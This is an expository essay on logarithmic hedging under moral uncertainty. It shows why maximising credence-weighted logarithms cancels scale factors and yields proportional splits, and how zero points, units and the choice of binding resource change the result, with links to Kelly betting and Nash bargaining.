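# Logarithmic hedging across value hypotheses: why scale cancels, and how the resource, its units and its zero point set the split

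## Dividing a budget when you are unsure what is valuable

Logarithmic hedging is a method of dividing a resource among rival accounts of what is valuable when you do not know which is right. It belongs to the study of decision-making under moral uncertainty, where people may have all the relevant facts and still not know what they ought to do. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the £20 would do in either case, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Theologians were already arguing over moral uncertainty in the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, and philosophers took it up again towards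 the end of the twentieth.

Many choices, unlike Alice's, allow a split. A foundation with a grant budget, for example, can give something to each side and has to decide how much.

A *value hypothesis* is a candidate account of what is valuable. It may be a moral theory, such as utilitarianism (the right act is the one that produces the most well-being), or a reward function, the formula that scores an artificial agent's behaviour while it learns. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents on several reward functions at once, one for each ethical theory. The *credence* in a value hypothesis is the probability that it is the right one, and credences sum to 1. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, also use credence for the share of a population that endorses a theory, so a credence of 0.5 can describe a person who thinks the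 theory is as likely to be right as wrong, or a group in which half the members endorse it. An option's *choiceworthiness* is how good it is according to one value hypothesis.

Most of the argument uses one small example, in which someone has a budget of 100 and credences of 0.6 in hypothesis A and 0.4 in hypothesis B. Under each hypothesis, only money spent on that hypothesis's projects has value, and this value rises linearly, so the hundredth unit does as much good as the first. If A's projects get x and B's get the rest, the division is worth x under A and 100 − x under B.

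### Why expected value gives everything to one side

The most popular rule in the field is *maximising expected choiceworthiness*: multiply each hypothesis's value for an option by the credence in that hypothesis, add up, and choose the option with the highest total. Its defenders argue by analogy. Expected value is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, so it should be the default for uncertainty about morality too. For the budget of 100 the total is

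0.6x + 0.4(100 − x) = 40 + 0.2x.

Moving a unit from B to A loses 0.4 and gains 0.6. This is true of every unit, so A gets all 100. That division scores 60, while a 60/40 split scores 52. A would also get all 100 if the credence in it were 0.51.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, work through a fuller version that they call Torn Up. Jane wants to give away her fortune. On one moral theory she should fund deworming pills for distant children, on the other she should support local soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60 per cent credence in the first theory, on which a dollar for deworming is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40 per cent in the second, on which the ratio is the other way round. If d per cent of the money goes to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the value is

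- on the first theory, 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d;
- on the second theory, d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d.

Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 260 + 0.8d. The total is 260 if Jane gives nothing to deworming, 308 if she gives it 60 per cent, and 340 if she gives it everything, so under this rule she should give it her whole budget.

Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should split the money 60/40 instead. They call the general view Proportionality, on which someone with x per cent credence in a theory should use x per cent of their resources as that theory recommends. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in something like this way. Kaczmarek and colleagues admit that the Torn Up case favours Proportionality, since the two charities neither help nor hinder each other and a great deal is at stake on both theories. A convinced maximiser can still reject the intuition. If the two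 theories' numbers are in the same unit, 340 is more than 308, and splitting the money loses value. The harder problem for the maximiser is whether the numbers are in the same unit.

### The winner depends on a scale factor

If we double every number on Jane's second theory, a dollar for soup kitchens counts 10 and a dollar for deworming counts 2. The moral theory is unchanged, since soup kitchens are still five times as good and every ranking of options is the same. But the expected total becomes 0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(1000 − 8d) = 460 − 0.8d, which is highest when d is zero, so all the money goes to soup kitchens.

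That number is a *scale factor*. Multiplying all of a hypothesis's values by a positive scale factor doesn't change its ranking of options or gambles. In the running example, the answer flips when B's scale factor passes 1.5.

| Scale factor on B's values | Expected choiceworthiness when A gets x | Best division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 + 0.2x | 100 to A |
| 1.5 | 60 | every division ties |
| 2 | 80 − 0.2x | 100 to B |

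The usual account of what such numbers mean relies on gambles, and it does not determine the correct scale factor. Suppose there are three options: best, middle and worst. Saying that the step from worst to middle is as large as the step from middle to best means that the middle option for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the other two. Judgements of this kind fix only the ratios between differences in value within one theory. If a set of numbers represents a theory, so does every set of the form k × (old number) + c, with k positive. The constant c does not affect an expected-value maximiser's choice, because it changes the total for every option by the same amount, but the factor k can decide the outcome, as the table shows.

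The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gave an example in reply to Chris_Leong's question *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?* (2019). It has two hypotheses with equal credence. On one, a human life and a chicken's life have the same value, and on the other, the human life is worth a million times as much. If the value of a human is set at 1 on both hypotheses, a chicken is worth either 1 or one millionth, which averages to about a half, so a human is worth about two chickens. If the value of a chicken is set at 1 on both instead, a human is worth either 1 or 1,000,000, which averages to about 500,000 chickens. Someone choosing between saving one person and saving a thousand chickens would save the chickens on the first calculation and the person on the second, even though the hypotheses and credences are the same.

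A commenter objected that one could convert between hypotheses by asking how much money one would pay to save a human life under each. Garrabrant answered that this only normalises on the dollar, where the earlier calculations normalised on a human or a chicken. The commenter then proposed effort, and ultimately one's own pleasure and pain, as the common unit. That is perhaps less arbitrary than using a chicken, but the choice of unit still needs to be justified.

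Brian Tomasik, on his site Reducing Suffering, explains that this trap is easy to miss because uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about how to value things look the same on paper. Suppose value is just the number of neurons firing per second in certain brain regions, and the only unknown is how many fire in an elephant. Every possible answer then uses the same unit, so averaging them is sound. Two rival views about *how to count* elephants share no such unit, so their average means nothing without a further decision. In his example, two elephants matter half as much as a human on one view and twice as much on the other. If the views are equally likely and the human counts as 1 on both, the elephants average 1.25 and the human 1. Multiplying the first view's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change that view, but the human then comes out ahead, 500.5 to 251.

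### Comparing across hypotheses

That further decision is an *intertheoretic comparison*, a judgement that a gain on one value hypothesis is larger or smaller than a gain on another. For example, one might claim that telling the truth instead of lying is three times as large a gain on a rule-based ethics as preventing one death is on utilitarianism. Maximising expected choiceworthiness requires such claims, and quite a few philosophers doubt that any are true.

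Their most general reason is the one above, that a theory's unit is arbitrary if its numbers only encode its ranking of options and gambles. Asking whether one theory's unit is bigger than another's then makes no more sense than asking whether a degree of temperature is longer than a minute. Edward Gracely, whom Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, argued that a moral system is a way of viewing reality and that "the differing visions of different systems cannot be ...". Some theories hardly have numbers at all. An absolutist ethics of duty sorts acts into the permitted and the forbidden, which leaves no obvious quantity to multiply by a credence.

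Even a common unit that seems natural can let one theory dominate the decision. MacAskill and colleagues report an example from Brian Hedden that compares total utilitarianism (maximise the sum of happiness) with average utilitarianism (maximise happiness per person), treating one unit of total happiness as equal to one unit of average happiness. Suppose a policy raises the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average happiness from 1 to 0.5. The total rises by 6 billion units while the average falls by half a unit. The gain is 12 billion times the loss, so the rule endorses the policy unless one is more than 99.99999999 per cent sure of the average view.

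MacAskill and colleagues doubt that comparison is hopeless. If two versions of utilitarianism agree about humans and differ only on whether animals count, saving a human life surely matters equally on both. People also say things like "Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong, and now she thinks it's outrageous", and they seem to mean something by it. An argument that rules out every such comparison, MacAskill and colleagues say, proves too much. This is a fair reply for closely related theories, but it does not extend much further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that looking for common ground offers little help between, say, utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. It may not even settle Garrabrant's case, because people who see the dispute as one about chickens will hold the value of a human fixed, while those who see it as one about how special humans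 are will do the same for the chicken.

Instead of adding, one could follow whichever theory has the highest credence, a policy called My Favourite Theory. It needs no comparisons of value between theories, but it gives all 100 to A and ignores the 0.4 credence in B. Johan Gustafsson once defended this policy but has since withdrawn his support. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, he shows that over a series of choices it can lead to results that are worse in expectation on every theory in which the agent has any credence. He extends the objection to several other methods that avoid such comparisons.

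### What a logarithm does to the scale

The logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise a fixed base to get that number. With base 10, the logarithm of 10 is 1, that of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3. Multiplying a number by 10 always adds 1 to its base-10 logarithm, and in general log(a × b) = log a + log b.

Each added unit therefore counts for less than the one before. Raising a share from 1 to 2 adds 0.30 to its logarithm, while raising it from 50 to 51 adds less than 0.01. Economists call this diminishing returns. The logarithm also falls without limit as a share approaches zero, so no division is worse than one that leaves a hypothesis with nothing.

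The proposal is to add up credence-weighted logarithms of value in place of credence-weighted values. For the budget of 100, that means choosing x to maximise

0.6 log x + 0.4 log(100 − x),

and the maximum falls at 60 for A and 40 for B, a *proportional split*. Now multiply B's values by 1,000. The logarithm of 1,000 × (100 − x) is 3 + log(100 − x), so after weighting by 0.4 the total goes up by 1.2. It goes up by 1.2 for every possible division, which means that the best division is still the best. The scale factor has dropped out.

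The logarithm comes in only when the agent combines hypotheses A and B. On hypothesis A alone, value still rises in a straight line. The rule therefore does not depend on whether the tenth soup kitchen does less good than the first. Returns may or may not diminish in this way, and for some goods the idea sounds wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, asks whether saving a third life counts for less because you have already saved two.

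Diminishing returns alone would not remove the scale either. Suppose that value on each hypothesis were the logarithm of its share, and the agent maximised expected choiceworthiness as before. With equal scales the answer would again be 60/40, a coincidence of the kind Kaczmarek and colleagues allow for. But doubling B's values would shift the best division to about 43 for A and 57 for B, because a factor outside the logarithm still multiplies. Only a factor inside the logarithm becomes an added constant, which doesn't affect the division.

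The *logarithmic rule* is to choose the division that maximises the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of each hypothesis's value above its zero point, the outcome from which its gains are counted. The agent has to choose that zero point, which can change the split under this rule but not under expected value. If B's projects already have 10 from another donor and the agent counts that money as part of B's share, the best division of the 100 becomes 66 for A and 34 for B. The agent also has to choose which resource to divide, since 60 per cent of the money may not buy 60 per cent of the staff or of the good opportunities. Finally, it has to choose the units in which to count each share. The split is the same in dollars or cents, but it can change if the agent counts results instead of money. If the good that A's projects do grows only with the square root of the money, the logarithm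 of that good is half as large, so A's credence of 0.6 counts as 0.3 and A's share of the budget drops from 60 to about 43.

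## Writing down the logarithmic rule and checking what cancels

To write the rule for any number of value hypotheses, number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let pᵢ be the credence in hypothesis i, xᵢ the amount of the resource that goes to it, and R the total. If value on hypothesis i rises in a straight line from nothing, it equals sᵢxᵢ, where sᵢ is the scale factor. The agent looks for the amounts that make

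p₁ log(s₁x₁) + p₂ log(s₂x₂) + …

as large as possible, while x₁ + x₂ + … = R.

### Deriving the proportional split

The scale factors drop out first, as they did with two hypotheses. Each adds a constant pᵢ log sᵢ to the objective, so the best split depends only on the sum of the terms pᵢ log xᵢ.

The natural logarithm, whose base is about 2.718, has a slope of exactly 1/x at x, so a little extra for hypothesis i raises the objective at a rate of pᵢ/xᵢ per unit. (Changing the base multiplies the whole objective by a constant, so the best division stays the same.) At a 50/50 split of the budget of 100, that rate is 0.6/50 = 0.012 for A and 0.4/50 = 0.008 for B, so money should move from B to A. At 70/30 the rates are about 0.009 and 0.013, so money should move back. At 60/40 both rates are 0.01, so moving money either way gains nothing.

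With more hypotheses the reasoning is the same. At the best division pᵢ/xᵢ is one and the same number for all of them. Call it λ, so that xᵢ = pᵢ/λ. Adding this up over the hypotheses gives R on the left and 1/λ on the right, because credences sum to 1. So λ = 1/R, and

xᵢ = pᵢR.

With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the logarithmic rule divides a budget of 100 into 50, 30 and 20. No other division scores as high under the rule, because the logarithm is strictly concave.

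Some authors write the rule as a product. The division that maximises 0.6 log x + 0.4 log(100 − x) also maximises x^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use this form for moral theories, raising each theory's gain to the power of the credence in it. A scale factor on B multiplies the product by the same amount at every division, so the best division stays the same. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) calls this property scale independence.

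The product form also shows that the way an agent lists its hypotheses doesn't matter. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that an agent may enter a theory once with credence 0.6 or twice, as identical copies with 0.3 each, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6. My Favourite Theory lacks this property. If an agent splits A, at 0.6, into two copies with 0.3 each, B becomes the favourite at 0.4.

The rule also works when there is no money to split. Suppose one option is better on theory A, another is better on theory B, and the agent can choose between them by lottery. If the agent measures gains on each theory from the option that is worse on that theory, the best lottery gives each option a probability equal to the credence in the theory on which it is better. With credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, the option that is better on A gets a 60 per cent chance.

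### Factors inside and outside the logarithm

A factor in front of the logarithm, unlike one inside it, does not cancel. Suppose the agent maximises the sum of pᵢaᵢ log xᵢ. An extra unit for hypothesis i is worth pᵢaᵢ/xᵢ, so the shares are proportional to pᵢaᵢ. If a is 1 for A and 3 for B, the shares are in the ratio 0.6 to 1.2, and the split changes from 60/40 to 33/67.

Such a factor appears when the logarithm describes the hypothesis's own values and the agent maximises expected choiceworthiness. The agent then needs to know whether doubling the money for B does three times as much good as doubling it for A. This agent's sum looks almost the same as the logarithmic rule's, so the two are easy to confuse.

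Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a small gain in wealth adds to a person's utility in proportion to the gain and in inverse proportion to the wealth he already has. Utility is then k log x + c, where x is wealth and k and c are constants. In *Daniel Bernoulli’s Utility*, Lynn compares choosing k and c to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. When only one person's values are involved, k doesn't affect the choice, because it multiplies the utility of every option alike. With two value hypotheses, each has its own k, and the ratio between them helps determine the split.

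There is a simple way to check whether a factor is a mere change of units. Because 3 log x = log(x³), putting a 3 in front of B's logarithm in the logarithmic rule amounts to saying that value on B rises with the cube of the money. On the original version of B, 50 for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between 100 and nothing. With cubes, the certain 50 counts for 125,000 and the coin toss averages 500,000. B now ranks gambles differently, which no scale factor could bring about. So an agent who writes the 3 has changed the hypothesis, or in effect the credence in it. (Whether freedom to rescale inside the logarithm is all that sceptics about intertheoretic comparison are asking for is a separate, philosophical question.)

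### Other curves bring the scale back

The logarithm isn't the only curve that bends downwards, and a square root would also spread the money around. Economists often use a family of power functions, v^(1−g)/(1−g), where v is the value and g measures risk aversion. At g = 0 the function is a straight line. The higher g is, the faster it flattens, and as g approaches 1 it turns into the logarithm, apart from a constant. If the agent applies such a function to sᵢxᵢ, weights by credence and adds up, an extra unit for hypothesis i is worth pᵢ × sᵢ^(1−g) × xᵢ^(−g). Making this equal across hypotheses gives shares proportional to

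(pᵢ × sᵢ^(1−g))^(1/g).

The scale factor remains unless g = 1. The table shows the split between A and B when their scales are equal and when B's scale is nine times A's.

| Risk aversion g | Equal scales | B's scale nine times A's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected value) | 100/0 | 0/100 |
| 0.5 | 69/31 | 20/80 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| 2 | 55/45 | 79/21 |
| very large | close to 50/50 | close to 90/10 |

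At g = 0.5, for example, A's entry in the second column is 0.6² = 0.36 and B's is (0.4 × 3)² = 1.44, which gives a 20/80 split. At g = 2, A's entry is √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and B's is √(0.4/9) ≈ 0.21.

B's larger scale has two effects. Each unit sent to B produces nine times as much value, but B also has nine times as much value already, so an addition of any given size counts for less. The first effect is larger when g is below 1, which moves money towards B, and the second is larger when g is above 1, which moves money away. For the logarithm (g = 1) they cancel exactly, because adding nine times as much to a holding nine times as large is the same percentage increase.

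The table covers only one family of curves, but a cake-cutting theorem rules out the rest. In *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015) consider rules that apply a smooth increasing function w to each person's value and maximise the sum of the results. They call a rule proportional if each of n people always gets at least 1/n of the cake by their own valuation. They prove that if such a rule is proportional whatever units people use, w must be a logarithm.

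The proof starts with a uniform cake worth 2a to Alice and 2b to Bob. A proportional rule must halve it, leaving Alice with a and Bob with b. If halving maximises the sum, moving a sliver from one person to the other cannot increase the sum, so a × w′(a) = b × w′(b), where w′ is the slope of w. Because a and b were arbitrary, v × w′(v) is the same for every v. Only the logarithm has this property, up to a constant factor and an added constant.

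Segal-Halevi and Sziklai treat all parties as equals, but the argument extends to unequal credences. If hypothesis i gets pᵢR, its value is v = sᵢpᵢR. An extra unit is then worth pᵢsᵢw′(v), which equals v × w′(v)/R. This is equal across hypotheses at every scale only if v × w′(v) is again constant.

Someone who prefers another curve could try to remove the scales beforehand by setting the value of the whole budget to 1 on every hypothesis. This helps a little in the cake problem, where all the power functions with g of 1 or more are then proportional in Segal-Halevi and Sziklai's sense. But under most of them, a person can end up with less when the cake grows, because its total value to some people grows too, which changes the normalisation. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that, among these rules, only the logarithmic one both guarantees everyone a fair share and never makes anyone worse off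 when there is more to divide. That seems an advantage for a foundation whose budget changes from year to year.

Welfare economics has a related result that doesn't assume any idea of a fair share. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) ask how to rank outcomes for a group when each member's utility has its own arbitrary unit. They require that an outcome better for everyone ranks higher, that small changes in utility never reverse a strict ranking, and that the ranking of two outcomes depends on no other outcome except perhaps one reference point. For outcomes where every member gains relative to that point, the ranking must follow a product of the gains, each raised to some positive power. If the members share a common unit, the possible rankings range from the plain sum to ones that give increasing weight to equality.

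Their illustration is a two-player game. Acting independently, the players get 2 each, while the best they could do together is 3 each, so the best total is 1.5 times the total they reach. Tripling the first player's payoffs doesn't change how either player behaves, but it raises the ratio of totals to 13/8, because a different outcome now has the highest total. The ratio of the products of their payoffs is 9/4 both before and after the tripling.

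According to these theorems, an agent that has no common scale and wants to maximise a sum of this kind should use logarithms. Using credences as the weights is an additional choice that the theorems don't require, though it is hard to think of a better one when the parties are hypotheses. Shilov and colleagues leave the powers open and suggest that they could stand for importance or bargaining power.

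### Shares follow credence times elasticity

So far value has been linear in money. More generally, let Vᵢ be the value on hypothesis i when it receives xᵢ, where each hypothesis cares only about its own share. The agent maximises the sum of pᵢ log Vᵢ. An extra unit for hypothesis i raises this sum by pᵢ times the ratio of the gain in value to the value already there. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses the same ratio to describe the best way to divide a cake among equally weighted agents, with each piece going to whoever has the highest ratio of gain to current holdings.

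*Elasticity* is the percentage rise in a hypothesis's value when its share of the resource rises by one per cent. In symbols, eᵢ is xᵢ times the slope of Vᵢ, divided by Vᵢ. The worth of an extra unit is therefore pᵢeᵢ/xᵢ. At the best division this is equal for all hypotheses that receive something, so

xᵢ is proportional to pᵢeᵢ.

Multiplying Vᵢ by a scale factor changes the slope and the value by the same proportion, so the elasticity doesn't change. In the straight-line case every elasticity is 1, which gives the proportional split again. The elasticity is 1/2 if value grows with the square root of the money and 3 if value grows with the cube, which is why the 3 in front of B's logarithm tripled B's weight.

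For many curves the elasticity depends on the share, and the rule must use the elasticity at the share finally chosen. Suppose A's projects run out of good opportunities, so that their value is x/(x + 50), reaching half its ceiling when A has 50 units. The elasticity is then 50/(x + 50). At the original share of 60 it is 0.45, which would give A a weight of 0.27 against B's 0.4, or about 40 per cent of the budget. But at a share of 40 the elasticity is about 0.56, which would raise A's share again. After a few repetitions of the calculation, the split settles at about 44 for A and 56 for B.

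This procedure is safe as long as the logarithm of each hypothesis's value is concave or linear. It can give the wrong answer for a project that achieves very little until it reaches a critical size and then achieves much more. In that case, one has to compare the candidate divisions directly.

### Kelly's horse race

The same sum of logarithms appeared in Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Kelly was looking for a practical meaning for the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information. He imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them.

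If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything he has, and at even money his capital doubles every time. Suppose instead that the wire is right 60 per cent of the time. Betting everything still gives the highest expected capital, which grows by a factor of 1.2 per bet, or about 6.2 over ten bets. But this average comes from a 0.6 per cent chance of having 1,024 times the original stake and a 99.4 per cent chance of having nothing.

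Kelly's gambler maximises the long-run rate of growth instead. If he bets a fraction f of his capital each time, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. The logarithm turns this string of multiplications into a sum, and over many bets the average per bet tends to

0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f).

The best f is 0.2. Starting with 100, the gambler bets 20 and ends up with 120 or 80. He would end up with the same amounts by betting 60 on the team the wire names and 40 on its opponents.

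Kelly then considers a bet with many possible outcomes, which we can treat as a horse race. Horse i wins with probability pᵢ, and the bookmaker then returns oᵢ dollars for each dollar bet on it. If the gambler bets a fraction bᵢ of his capital on horse i and it wins, his capital is multiplied by bᵢoᵢ. His growth rate is the sum of pᵢ log(bᵢoᵢ), which is the objective from the start of this derivation with stakes in place of shares and odds in place of scale factors. The odds add only a constant that doesn't depend on the stakes, and the best stakes equal the probabilities. As Kelly put it, "the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!"

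Suppose the gambler has 100 and there are two horses, with a 60 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of winning.

| Odds on the two horses | Kelly's stakes | Capital if the first wins | Capital if the second wins | Growth per race | Stakes that maximise expected capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 60/40 | 120 | 80 | 2% | 100/0 |
| 1.67 and 2.5 | 60/40 | 100 | 100 | 0% | every division ties |
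| 1.25 and 5 | 60/40 | 75 | 200 | 11% | 0/100 |

The odds greatly affect how fast the gambler gets rich, but they don't change how he should bet. But someone who maximises expected capital switches from one horse to the other as the odds change, just as a maximiser of expected choiceworthiness switches from A to B as the scale factor changes.

Kelly's result holds only if the gambler bets all his money and the track takes no cut. If he keeps some cash back because the track takes a cut, the odds do affect his stakes.

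*A resource theory of gambling* (2025) describes how the odds affect the gambler's wealth by treating them as the bookmaker's probabilities. Odds of 1.25 and 5 correspond to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Each race multiplies the gambler's wealth by the fraction of it he staked on the winner divided by the bookmaker's probability for that winner, here 0.6/0.8 or 0.4/0.2. He gains in the long run if his probabilities are closer to the truth than the bookmaker's.

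The loss from betting in the wrong proportions doesn't depend on the odds either. Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister's *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (2019) splits the growth rate into a part fixed by the odds and the probabilities and a penalty for stakes bᵢ that differ from the probabilities pᵢ. The penalty is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/bᵢ). For someone who should bet 60/40, betting 50/50 lowers the growth factor by 2 per cent per race, and betting 90/10 lowers it by 27 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a budget split between two value hypotheses. Under the rule, someone unsure whether their credence in A is 0.5 or 0.6 loses little by using the wrong one, but leaving a serious hypothesis with almost nothing carries a large penalty.

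Bleuler and colleagues also work out the stakes for gamblers with other attitudes to risk, which follow the power-function formula above with the odds as scale factors. A gambler who cares only about expected return puts everything on one horse. An extremely cautious gambler ignores the probabilities and bets in inverse proportion to the odds, which guarantees the same payout whichever horse wins. Kelly's gambler is between these two and sets the stakes using only the probabilities.

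The mathematics of the horse race carries over completely to value hypotheses, but Kelly's reason for using the logarithm does not. He uses it because the gambler reinvests his winnings over many races, so that his gains multiply and luck averages out. He says explicitly that it has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week and he could not reinvest the winnings, Kelly says, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

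Uncertainty about value looks more like the second case, or worse. A different horse can win each week, but if hypothesis A is right today, it will presumably be right next year too, so there is no long run in which A is right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who splits a budget 60/40 between moral theories therefore needs a different reason from Kelly's.

### Kelly betting and Nash bargaining as one pattern

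Bargaining theory offers such a reason. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement. If each gain is raised to the power of the corresponding credence, maximising the product is equivalent to following the logarithmic rule.

Scott Garrabrant, who came up with the comparison of humans and chickens, treats bargaining and betting in *Geometric Rationality* (2022) as two of several techniques that tend to maximise what he calls the *geometric expectation*. To calculate it, one raises each possible value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results, whereas for an ordinary expectation one multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. The logarithm of the geometric expectation is the expected logarithm, so whatever maximises one maximises the other.

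In the running example, the 60/40 split has a geometric expectation of 60^0.6 × 40^0.4, or about 51. An even split has 50, a 90/10 split has about 37, and giving everything to A has zero. The geometric expectation is in the original units, which makes it easier to interpret than the logarithm of a dollar amount.

A Kelly bettor maximises the geometric expectation of wealth, with probabilities over which horse wins. Nash bargaining does the same with utility. One imagines choosing for a group without knowing which member one is, and the probabilities are over who one might be. For value hypotheses, the probabilities are over which hypothesis is right.

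Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, lists three things to know when choosing for a group in this way: the probability of being each person, the zero point of each person's utility, and its scale factor. Maximising the average requires the probabilities and the scale factors. Maximising the position of the worst-off requires the zero points and the scale factors. Garrabrant has some ideas about how to find the probabilities and the zero points, but he writes "I got nothing" about the scale factors. Maximising the geometric expectation requires only the probabilities and the zero points.

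He also proves that, for given probabilities and zero points, some set of scale factors makes maximizing the average and maximizing the utility of the worst-off lead to the same choice. That choice is the one with the highest geometric expectation. The proof rescales everyone's utility to equal 1 at that choice. In the running example, the value becomes x/60 on A and (100 − x)/40 on B. The credence-weighted average is then 0.01x + 0.01(100 − x), which is 1 for every division, so no division has a higher average than 60/40. The 60/40 division is also best for the worse-off side, since any other division puts one of the two values below 1.

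On these scales, a unit of money does 1.5 times as much good on B as on A, which is the factor at which a maximiser of expected choiceworthiness is indifferent between all divisions. This factor is a result of the calculation, and with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 it would be about 2.3, even though the projects and hypotheses would be the same. The proof therefore gives no independent evidence about how much A's goods matter compared with B's. It does show that a 60/40 split is compatible with caring about the total and about the worst-off, if one accepts whatever scales the calculation produces.

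Garrabrant recommends Nash bargaining as a default when there is no principled way to compare utilities, and adds that one might want it for fairness even if there were one. Fairness between people is easy to care about because their lives can go well or badly. That reason doesn't apply to value hypotheses, and if one is false, nobody loses anything when it gets a small share. So a maximiser can reasonably ask why the agent should treat its hypotheses as parties with claims.

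## Choosing the resource to divide

An agent that gives each hypothesis a share equal to its credence must still choose which resource to divide. The total R in the derivation, and the amounts that add up to it, could be dollars, hours or something else. Kaczmarek and colleagues define Proportionality in terms of the agent's "overall endowment of resources". *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022), an earlier and more informal version of their bargaining approach, takes the resources to be "your money and time". Dividing money and dividing time can give different answers, because a 60/40 split of the money is rarely a 60/40 split of the time.

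The logarithmic rule divides whatever the budget constraint limits, so the first task is to find the constraint that *binds*. A constraint binds if the agent could do better with a little more of the resource. A foundation with more good applicants than it can fund is limited by money, and a volunteer with a few free evenings and no expenses is limited by hours. A research group that rents processors can buy more, so its limit is money, while a group with a fixed allocation on a shared machine is limited by processor time. If the agent has to take one option whole, the only thing left to divide may be the probability that each hypothesis determines the choice.

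### Money or hours

Suppose that A's and B's projects both consist of hours of work, and that on each hypothesis every hour on its own projects does as much good as the last. An hour of A's work costs 4 and an hour of B's costs 1. If A gets x out of a budget of 100, that pays for x/4 hours, and the rest pays for 100 − x hours of B's work. The agent maximises

0.6 log(x/4) + 0.4 log(100 − x).

The price of 4 is a factor inside the logarithm, so it drops out like any other scale factor. The best division is 60/40 in money, which buys 15 hours for A and 40 for B. Other fixed prices would change the hours but not the division of money.

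Now suppose someone takes a credence of 0.6 in A to mean that A should get 60 per cent of the hours. Six hours for A and four for B cost 28, so the budget of 100 covers about 36 hours, and A's hours cost about 86 of it.

| Situation | Money for A and B | Hours for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Money limited to 100, split 60/40 | 60 and 40 | 15 and 40 |
| Money limited to 100, hours split 60/40 | 86 and 14 | 21 and 14 |
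| Hours limited to 100, money plentiful, hours split 60/40 | 240 and 40 | 60 and 40 |

Value can be measured in hours, as in the formula above, which still gives a 60/40 split of the money. The second row is wrong because it fixes the proportions of the hours when money is the limited resource. At that division, another unit of money would raise B's hours by 7 per cent and A's by only 1.2 per cent, so even after weighting by credence it is worth four times as much on B's side. The agent is dividing its money as if its credence in A were 0.86.

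In the third row, splitting the hours is correct. A charity that cannot hire anyone, but has plenty of money for the other costs of its projects, should divide its staff's time 60/40 and accept that 86 per cent of the spending goes to A. The logarithmic rule doesn't support splitting hours when money is the scarce resource, though someone might still prefer to do so as a matter of fair effort, because an hour feels like the same sacrifice whichever cause it serves.

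The simplest way to detect a wrong choice is to check which resource is left over. Dividing the money 60/40 takes 55 hours of work. If the staff have more than 55 hours available, some of their time is left over and money is the binding constraint. If they have fewer than about 36, a 60/40 split of the hours leaves money unspent, so hours are the binding constraint. Between those two figures, both limits matter, and the agent has to divide the two resources together.

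Another check is to change a price. If the price of an hour of A's work rises from 4 to 8, someone who still splits the hours 60/40 within the budget will raise A's share of the money from 86 to 92 per cent. B then loses nearly half its money, although neither the credences nor B's projects have changed. If money is the binding constraint, this sensitivity to prices shows that hours are the wrong resource to divide.

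### Dividing chances when the options are indivisible

Many moral choices involve no budget to split. In a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Trolley, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path, which would kill him. You have 10 per cent credence in a theory on which you should push him and 90 per cent in a theory on which pushing him violates his rights. A partial version of the act doesn't help. If you could dangle George's legs over the track, so that he survived and the trolley killed only one stranger, you would still violate his rights.

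As the derivation showed, the logarithmic rule can divide probability instead of money. Kaczmarek and colleagues divide probability in their own bargaining theory. They imagine that each moral theory has a representative with a lottery ticket, whose chance of winning equals the credence in that theory. The winner decides what the agent does. Before the draw, the representatives can make deals about what each would do if they won, and each tries to maximize expected value according to its own theory.

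These deals can remove the need for a draw. In another of their cases, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and both are about to flood. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals inside it and drowns those in the other, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. The agent gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much.

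| Choice | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |
| Coin toss between the first two | 15 | 7.5 |

Without a deal, the representatives face the coin toss. Both do better by agreeing to leave the shafts alone whoever wins, so the agent blocks neither shaft.

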